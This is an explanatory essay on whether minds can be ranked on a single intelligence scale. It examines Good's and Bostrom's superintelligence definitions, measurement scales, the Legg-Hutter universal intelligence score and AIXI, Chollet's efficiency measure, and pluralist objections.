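# Can intelligence be measured on a single scale, and could a machine stand above the best human minds on it?

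## What it would mean to rank minds on one scale

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to use information to reach goals, and it comes in degrees. People compare one another by it, psychologists measure it with IQ tests, and since the 1960s mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether a machine could have more of it than any human being. The phrase "smarter than any human" seems to presuppose that minds can be placed on a line, with mice low down, people further up and room above them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption, which they call the linear model of intelligence. The model holds that all intelligent beings have a place, at least approximately, on a one-dimensional scale from less to more intelligent. Rejecting it matters less than one might expect for whether a machine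 could surpass us, because the two best-known definitions of such a machine do not involve a scale.

### Two definitions without a unit

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and he called the runaway process that would follow an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ..." (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel).

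Both definitions compare a machine with people one activity at a time. Neither provides a unit for how much better the machine is, or a rule for weighing a loss at one activity against a win at another. Good does not need such a rule, because his machine outperforms people at every activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, so applying his definition requires a small judgement about which activities are important. Most people would not call a machine superintelligent if it beat everyone at everything except understanding speech, but they would if it failed only at guessing the weight of a cake.

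The definitions also differ over which humans a superintelligence must outperform. Good compares it with the cleverest person alive. Bostrom compares it with "humans" in one definition and, in another that he concedes is vague, with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The second wording, which Wilks (2019) discussed in a lecture at Gresham College, raises the human standard but reduces the domains from virtually all to many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much higher standard. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the date because human performance rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by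 building one and giving it the task.

*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the most explicit version of ranking minds contest by contest. It grades performance separately in each domain, from subhuman through par-human to strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal (nobody could do better). Again, the grades have no unit and are not combined into a total. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers games like noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a competent human.

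### Order, distance and zero

A single scale first requires a complete order. Of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equal, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Numbers that record only this order form what the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified as an ordinal scale. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest mineral to 10 for the hardest. The step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers that keep the minerals in the same order would work as well.

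On an interval scale, the distances between values are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But Celsius sets its zero by convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10; in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. To say that one temperature is twice another, we need a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as Kelvin. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, placed the assessment of intelligence somewhere between ordinal and interval measurement, writing that psychologists use ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales" and have no need to define zero intelligence. An IQ of 140 therefore does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

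Some physicists denied that ordering alone counts as measurement. An ordering would still be enough to support the claim that a machine is "smarter than any human", but several other claims people make require more. For example, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two gaps requires an interval scale.

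Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve of intelligence over time presupposes a linear ordering, but it requires more than that. Suppose five successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Replacing each score with its base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the machines in the same order but turns exponential growth into linear growth. There is a fact about which description is right only if distances between scores have meaning, and saying that intelligence itself doubles at each step also requires a true zero. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responds by admitting only measures that accord well enough with intuitive ones. That restriction is reasonable, but it relies on intuition instead of a unit to compare differences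 in intelligence.

Speed is easy to measure on a single scale because seconds have a true zero. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter where Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster. The guide remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

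### Three tasks, one person and two machines

An invented example shows which comparisons between minds require a single scale and which don't. An examiner marks a person and two machines out of ten for algebra, translation and finding things in a cluttered room. The right-hand columns combine the three marks in three ways.

| | Algebra | Translation | Cluttered room | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Geometric mean |
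|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.94 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.00 |
| Machine B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.85 |

Machine A beats the person at everything. This relation is usually called dominance. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights will put A ahead, because each term in A's total is larger than the matching term in the person's. A would also stay ahead if the examiner re-marked any of the papers on a different scale, for example by squaring the algebra marks. Dominance needs only an ordinal scale for each task and no rate of exchange between tasks.

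Machine B is better than the person at algebra and translation but much worse in the cluttered room, so neither dominates the other. A does not dominate B either, because B is better at two of the three tasks. The three test-takers form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs have no order because each member is better at something. To rank B and the person on one scale, somebody has to build a composite index, a single score made by weighting the task results and adding them up.

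The ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, B leads the person by 7.3 to 6. If the cluttered room counts for 80 percent and the other two tasks share the rest equally, B trails by 3.6 to 5.3. With the remainder still shared equally, the lead changes when the room's weight passes about 54 percent, and the marks themselves don't determine what that weight should be. Even with fixed weights, the ranking depends on how the marks are combined. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three marks and takes the cube root, also treats the tasks equally but puts the person narrowly ahead, since 6 × 7 × 5 is 210 and 10 × 10 × 2 is 200.

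Researchers who score AI systems meet the same difficulty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes an "AGI Score" for progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. The score weights ten cognitive domains at 10 percent each. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90 percent on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage would still get nine points out of a hundred for its speed. Reynolds doubts whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent at all.

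Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the published domain scores of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that year, and changed only the kind of average. The arithmetic mean is 58 percent, the geometric mean is 16 percent, and the harmonic mean, which is lowered even more by weak domains, is zero. The geometric mean would also be zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, if Fourati had not set a tiny minimum for every score. Fourati argues for the stricter averages on the grounds that strength in one faculty cannot make up for the absence of another. This is a substantive claim about how minds work, and someone who wants a machine only for algebra and translation could reasonably ignore it.

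None of this is a problem for ranking machine A. To place A above all humans, and not just above one examinee, we compare it with the best person at each task. If the highest marks anyone has earned are 8 for algebra, 8.5 for translation and 8 for the room, A is above every human on these tasks, even if three different people hold the records. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same comparison. It proposes reporting a profile over ten cognitive faculties, and one of its hypothetical systems outscores the best member of a human sample on all ten, a comparison that needs no overall score.

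In practice the test would be looser than it looks. Their human sample would be ordinary adults with at least a secondary education, so it is unlikely to include the world's best mathematician, and they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Each faculty score also combines several tasks, which again requires weights. On the other hand, each added task is another chance for dominance to fail. Superiority over humans can still be well defined without a single scale, but the scale matters when profiles cross, as B's crosses the person's.

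How often the capability profiles of two minds cross, with each mind stronger in some areas, is an empirical question. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several AI systems and found profiles of broadly the same shape at different heights, with language among the strongest capabilities and action planning among the weakest. A composite index loses little information when comparing systems like these, because most choices of weights will rank them in much the same way. It may lose a great deal when comparing a machine with a person, since the two profiles may differ in shape. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AI to reach the median human level on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

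Among people, too, those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A general factor is a statistical variable that summarises what such correlated scores have in common, and a person's standing on it helps predict how they will do on a test they have not yet taken. In people, this factor is called *g*. Two people with the same *g* can still have different strengths, each outscoring the other on some tests. *g* also describes only the group that took the tests, and Chalmers warns that correlations which hold among humans need not hold across artificial systems.

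### Three questions and four views

There are three questions, and an answer to one need not settle the others. The first is whether a single scale of intelligence exists. The second is whether a machine could be above us, either on such a scale or by dominance. The third is what might stop it if it could, whether the design of particular machines or limits that apply to every mind. For example, someone could accept a single scale and think that humans are already near the top of it, or reject the scale and still expect machine A to exist.

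Chalmers applies the latter combination to Good's argument. He replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, one that can be used to increase itself and one that people care about. Programming ability might be the first and some kind of reasoning the second. The argument then assumes that people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that gains in programming ability bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to build still better programmers, and that large enough gains in programming always bring some gain in reasoning. If these assumptions hold, reasoning ability will come to far exceed ours unless something interrupts the process, and the argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence. The assumption of proportionate gains still requires meaningful distances, but only along one ability, where they are easier to establish than for minds as a whole.

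There are four main views on this question. The first is that a general scale can be defined mathematically. The Legg-Hutter score, for instance, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. The second, held by Chilson and Schwitzgebel among others, is that minds cannot be put in a single order, because there are very many goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. The third is that human minds are already universal, able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so machines can add only speed and storage. The fourth, which descends from Good, is that minds far above the best humans are possible. The case for this view depends more on machine A than on a scale.

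## The view that one general scale can be defined mathematically

An examiner who combines several marks into one score has to choose the tasks and the weights, and that choice determined whether machine B ranked above the person. Defenders of a single scale have a good answer, which is to define the tasks and weights mathematically, without reference to any human test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed scoring an agent on every task a computer could set, giving simpler tasks more weight.

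They started with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and identified what the definitions had in common. From this they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, reasoning, planning and memory count as part of intelligence because they help an agent achieve its goals, and useful abilities that no human has would count for the same reason.

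### From a definition to a number

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, then sees the coins and earns a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess and almost any puzzle or exam fit the same form. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, which only has to find out what brings rewards.

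An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. This limit keeps the totals finite. It also means they don't have to choose how to weigh immediate rewards against later ones, because that weighting is already built into the size and timing of each environment's rewards.

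Apart from the cap, the only condition on an environment is that a computer program could calculate its probabilities, given enough time. This allows for games of chance, and probably for the physical world, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A string of a trillion random bits almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of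 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π adds up its values in all environments μ, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

This is a composite index like the examiner's, but with infinitely many tasks and a rule for the weights.

The argument for the rule is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simple hypotheses.

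The formula puts simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than either, because it can exploit regularities in many environments. Remembering two steps instead of one raises its score, and also planning two steps ahead raises it further. Legg and Hutter argue for these rankings rather than calculating them, and they concede that it is usually hard to show which of two more complex agents scores higher.

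Every agent's score is a number, so any two agents can be ranked. The difference between their scores is also meaningful, because it equals the difference in their expected reward under the chosen weights. But the scale has no true zero. Some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so even a random agent scores above zero.

### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights 2^(−K) as initial probabilities, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Before each action, it considers all possible futures in all the environments that remain and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate drive to explore because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, when an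 unfamiliar action is likely to reveal something useful, the calculation already includes the later rewards from that knowledge.

AIXI has the best average score, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty 10-dollar notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds every sensible player will be answering yes, but the man plans to shoot whoever says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may survive by luck. The sensible policy still scores higher on average because it works in most of the simple environments that look like this one.

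Nobody can compute AIXI or the score. To know K for an environment, we would have to know that no program shorter than the one we've found produces it. Some shorter programs will keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. A search can keep finding shorter programs to improve an estimate of K, but we can't in general tell when it has found the shortest. Even if we knew K, AIXI would have to work through an unmanageable number of futures.

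Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable" and look for a practical approximation. The obvious method is to generate environment programs at random, test the agent in each and weight the results by program length. An older test, the C-test, is computable because it replaces K with a related measure that also counts a program's running time. Test-takers give the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j (answer m, complexity 9) or c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (answer d, complexity 14). People have taken the C-test with plausible results, but it only tests prediction, whereas the Legg-Hutter score also covers environments in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

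Ordinary programs can in principle come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. An agent could use a look-up table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to some distant step, after which the discounted rewards are too small to matter. Nobody could fill in such a table, and it would be enormous. Legg and Hutter are willing to call such an agent intelligent because they care only about how well it performs. They point out that we would not rank a rat with human abilities above humans just because its brain was smaller.

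Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to describe a continuum of intelligence. They place AGI at about the median human level, superintelligence much further along, and AIXI at the end. They do not set exact thresholds, because their purposes require only that AGI and superintelligence lie far apart. They describe their use of the score as "not literal". It gives a formal basis to the idea of testing intelligence on wider and wider classes of tasks. They would accept a narrower class, such as tasks of current and future human interest, even though some of AIXI's guarantees would then be lost.

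They also remark that, given ideal algorithms, the score may rise smoothly with computing power, while the abilities of real systems are jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A jagged machine still has a place on the continuum, but we could not tell from that place which tasks it fails. Since AIXI is a method of learning, the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure. To compare AIXI with a finished model, we would first have to give AIXI the model's training data. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI will eventually overtake it as the set becomes broader.

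The theory establishes that the scale has a top, but we do not know how far below it humans are. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to surpass humans for other reasons, chiefly that digital systems are easy to speed up and copy.

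### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. Suppose a program sees the bits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess the next one. If all sixteen four-bit strings are equally likely, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. The same is true after any other three bits, so no method of guessing beats a coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for sorting things into n categories. The expected share of unseen cases that an algorithm gets wrong is (n − 1)/n for every algorithm, which is half for two categories and nine-tenths for ten.

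This result doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score, where it would leave little to rank. The theorem assumes that all possibilities are equally likely, but the score's weights, 2^(−K), are very unequal. A result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows how odd that assumption is. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in half a million has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Averaging over all strings therefore means averaging over worlds that consist almost entirely of noise, where there is nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption misguided and says that it "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations". When simpler possibilities get more weight, a thousand zeros in a row make another zero much more likely than a one, and an agent that can spot patterns will do better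 than one that can't.

This answer to the no-free-lunch argument depends on an assumption about the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Experience gives us good reason to think that the world has patterns, which is enough to defeat the no-free-lunch argument, but it doesn't tell us exactly how much more a simple environment should count, or even which of two environments is simpler. The answers to both questions can change the ranking.

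### How one bit can reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program that describes an environment depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which the program runs. An environment with a short description on one machine may need a longer one on another, just as a recipe can be shorter if the cook already knows how to make a white sauce.

Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere except in three environments. On machine 1, the shortest programs for these environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits. On machine 2, they take 1, 3 and 3 bits.

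| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Agent B's value | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |
| Weights, machine 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Weights, machine 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

B leads on machine 1 and A leads on machine 2, although each agent behaves the same way in both cases. The only difference is one extra bit in one program.

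Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But a 100-bit translator can still change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. This does little harm when the task is only to predict a sequence, because it adds at most a fixed number of errors and the evidence eventually corrects them, but an agent that has to act may never see the evidence it needs to correct its errors.

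Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Their machine gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. A version of AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it can't discover that the real environment contains no such trap. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will collect a third of the possible rewards, while random guessing would collect half.

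AIXI can therefore score close to the lowest possible value if its own reference machine differs from the one that sets the weights. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score close to the highest possible. For agents with a fixed lifespan, there is also a machine on which all policies are equally good. The paper concludes that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

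Another of their theorems implies that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so Machine A can dominate every human only on a restricted list of tasks, such as those that people care about. If two agents respond differently to the same history, we can write an environment that reproduces this history and then gives whichever agent we choose the full reward forever and the other nothing. We can therefore always find weights that put either agent ahead.

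One reply is that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much change the order of the simple agents they considered. However, nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

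We could allow only machines with short translators to and from an agreed standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard, and the rule might still allow the bad machines. Suppose the machine with the trap makes AIXI keep to its policy whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. This machine can imitate the ordinary one with programs only 10 bits longer. The extra length needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the program for the policy, which is very short for "do nothing".

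Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that, on average over time, approaches the best possible performance whatever the reference machine, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Changing the agent also leaves the weights in the score unchanged. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggest training an approximate universal agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources, though someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

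The theorems prove that weights can produce absurd rankings. They do not prove that scales based on two ordinary programming languages would rank a person and a chess computer in different orders, and it would be surprising if they did. Each reference machine gives a scale that ranks all agents, but mathematics alone does not single out one of these scales. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point to a more basic assumption behind all of them, that we can meaningfully compare different environments and combine the results into one measure.

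### Scoring efficiency instead of results

The Legg-Hutter score measures results, and the AI researcher François Chollet thinks that developers can buy results. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become excellent at a task and still be unable to handle anything new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Schematically, each task contributes:

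skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of a solution the system contained before training. Experience measures the relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that cannot be derived from the system's starting state combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. All three are divided by the length of the solution. To get the score, we multiply each task's contribution by the value we place on that task, then average the results over a chosen set of tasks.

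For example, suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, the task contributes 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, to its score. If the second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.5, the task contributes 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5. The first system gets twice the score because it needed half as much information to reach the same skill.

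The formula yields one number only after somebody has chosen the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this. He rejects a single absolute scale and argues that we should measure intelligence on tasks relevant to humans, because we can't currently assess any wider range meaningfully. He also draws a different lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem: a learner has to make assumptions about the world, and people learn quickly because they are born with useful ones about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so his score still depends on the choice of reference machine and nobody can calculate it exactly.

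Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the upper limit, so his definition allows for machines more intelligent than us. Oddly, though, a machine could beat the best person at every task and still score below an ordinary adult because it needed vastly more training data, even though Good would call it ultraintelligent. To find out what the machine can do, someone would need to look at its skills separately, because the formula combines them with what it took to acquire them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion reduces to it.

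### Separating capability from generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single score with two numbers. The first, capability, is the area under a curve that plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty, and it shows roughly how difficult a task the agent can manage. The second, generality, is higher the more the agent's successes are concentrated among the easier tasks. A perfectly general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

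Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while a patchy agent solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. To measure generality, we first multiply the success rate at each level by the difficulty and add up the results (strictly, an integral). This gives 12.5 for the steady agent and 25 for the patchy one. We then double this figure, subtract the square of the capability, and take the square root of the result to get the spread, which is 0 for the steady agent and 5 for the patchy one. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for the steady agent and 0.2 for the patchy one.

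The distinction between capability and generality appears in test results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series from the C-test. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed on easy ones with other patterns. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was only 0.03, so neither measure was much use for predicting the other. In a comparison of humans, macaques and neural networks at recognising objects, the correlation was 0.92, though the experiment's design may have produced it.

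If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can solve every task that the other can, so ranking them by capability alone gives the same order as dominance. With real agents, the more capable one may still fail at easy tasks.

Both numbers depend on how we measure difficulty. The researchers analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they counted a flower as difficult if its closest matches belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest capability. When they instead used the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear method had the highest. For the letter series, a computational measure of complexity predicted well which ones people found hard, but the same tasks are not always hard for both people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is difficult for most people and trivial for a calculator,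 yet a difficulty scale has to give that task a single value.

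## The view that minds cannot be put in a single order

Each of the scales described so far depends on a choice somebody made. The examiner chose weights, Legg and Hutter chose a reference machine, and Chollet chose a set of tasks. Pluralists, who think that intelligence is many abilities, see the need for these choices as a sign that no single quantity lies behind all intelligent behaviour. If one did, we could hope to find the right weights by studying it. Some pluralists conclude only that we should stop ranking minds. Others conclude that no machine could be smarter than us, a stronger claim that doesn't follow from the first.

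### The squirrel and the center fielder

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, makes the stronger claim that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, he complains that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a line rising from small animals to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine increasing it further.

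Kelly asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such order, although zoologists have found many differences in how animals think. He writes that a squirrel can remember for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He gives no source for the figure, but Oldenburg and colleagues cite research on a similar case, Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family that keeps track of thousands of seed stores.

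Kelly also compares the line with the old ladder of evolution. He is right that bacteria are as highly evolved as people, since every living species has some three billion years of ancestors behind it. But this doesn't show that species can't be ranked by intelligence. Cheetahs and tortoises also have equally long ancestries, and we can still rank them by speed. A comment in the magazine The New Atlantis sides with Kelly on the grounds that dogs, crows and chimps are equally well adapted to their niches. Bacteria are equally well adapted to theirs, but few people would call them as intelligent as chimps.

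The squirrel is better evidence. Squirrels remember locations better than we do and are worse at other things, so neither species dominates the other. But the example works only because we can compare the two species at a single ability, and Kelly himself writes that squirrels exceed humans in this type of cognition. He accepts comparisons one ability at a time and objects only to adding them up. *Three Modes of Cognition*, which he wrote in February 2026, compares people with machines in the same way. He grants that the book-learning of language models already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", but thinks they lack a sound grasp of the physical world and cannot go on learning from their mistakes. If a machine can be ahead of us in one mode and behind in two, we know what it would mean for it to be ahead in all three.

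The chance that a machine would beat the best people at every mental ability depends partly on how many abilities there are. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, Kelly guesses that there are dozens or hundreds of basic elements of thought, and a trial table he made with ChatGPT's help has 49. Suppose a machine had a 90 percent chance of beating the best person at each of the 49. If those chances were independent, its chance of winning at all of them would be about 0.6 percent. That chance could be close to 90 percent if the same improvements raised every ability together. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of abilities until we know how strongly they are correlated.

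The computer scientist Ed Felten answers Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton blog. He leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate abilities, but argues that "smarter" would still have meaning if it were. His example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting hard. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, and therefore far better at the job. If machines overtake us in this way, he expects them to do so in one dimension after another, with no single date on which they pass us.

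A reader of the blog objected that we know the component skills of center fielding but have no such list for intelligence. That gap matters for a theory of the mind, but Felten needs only a list of tasks, which we can draw up from what people do without knowing which mental components they use. People will always be able to dispute whether borderline tasks belong on the list, just as they could with Bostrom's "virtually all domains."

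### The human standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most careful case for pluralism. They start from a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but argue that nobody can add up performance over all goals and environments without making arbitrary choices, and that using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem.

The standard for intelligence tends to change once machines meet it. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that it had never been enough. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. This history is awkward but not decisive, since people may have learned that chess takes less intelligence than they had thought.

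The standard is also vague. To make it precise, we would have to divide all cognition into types of task, weight them, measure a system on each and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if one scheme of this kind gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Fourati, for example, averaged the same GPT-5 scores in different ways and got widely different results.

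*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the "human" in "human-level" is no clearer than the "level". People differ in education, culture and the tools they can use, and there is no agreed limit on time or equipment for the comparison. Comparing a machine with the best person at each task avoids the problem of differences between people, but someone still has to set the rules about time and tools.

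Chilson and Schwitzgebel's third complaint is that the human standard is arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they could be the measure instead. Humans have a tiny working memory, read and calculate slowly, and soon forget what they have learned. They can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail at once in interstellar space or the deep sea. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our echolocation, and just as unfair for us to call a language model stupid after leaving its server in a desert without power.

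These problems would shrink if a real, unified capacity lay behind success at all the different tasks, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene, grasping things with five fingers and noticing that someone is upset all take very complex processing, but it isn't clear why these belong in one construct with verbal puzzles. We would ignore a large part of what human minds do if we left vision out, but including it means deciding how much it counts.

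These problems make an exact score arbitrary, but not every ranking. A short version of the paper on Schwitzgebel's blog describes the order that the linear model implies, which rises from nematodes through frogs, cats and apes to humans. It would be hard to construct a plausible Model Y that put a nematode above a person. Where all the plausible models agree, the ranking doesn't depend on which one we choose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this when they grant that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Bostrom did the same in 2014, when he put the best AI system far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". The vagueness is more damaging to his claim that machines will at some point reach parity with us, because plausible models may place that point years apart or imply that it never comes.

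Whether a test's bias toward humans is a problem also depends on what we want to know. A test built around human interests would be a badly skewed measure of intelligence in general. But if we want to know whether machines could surpass us at science, business or war, it is reasonable to test those tasks, even though they reflect human interests.

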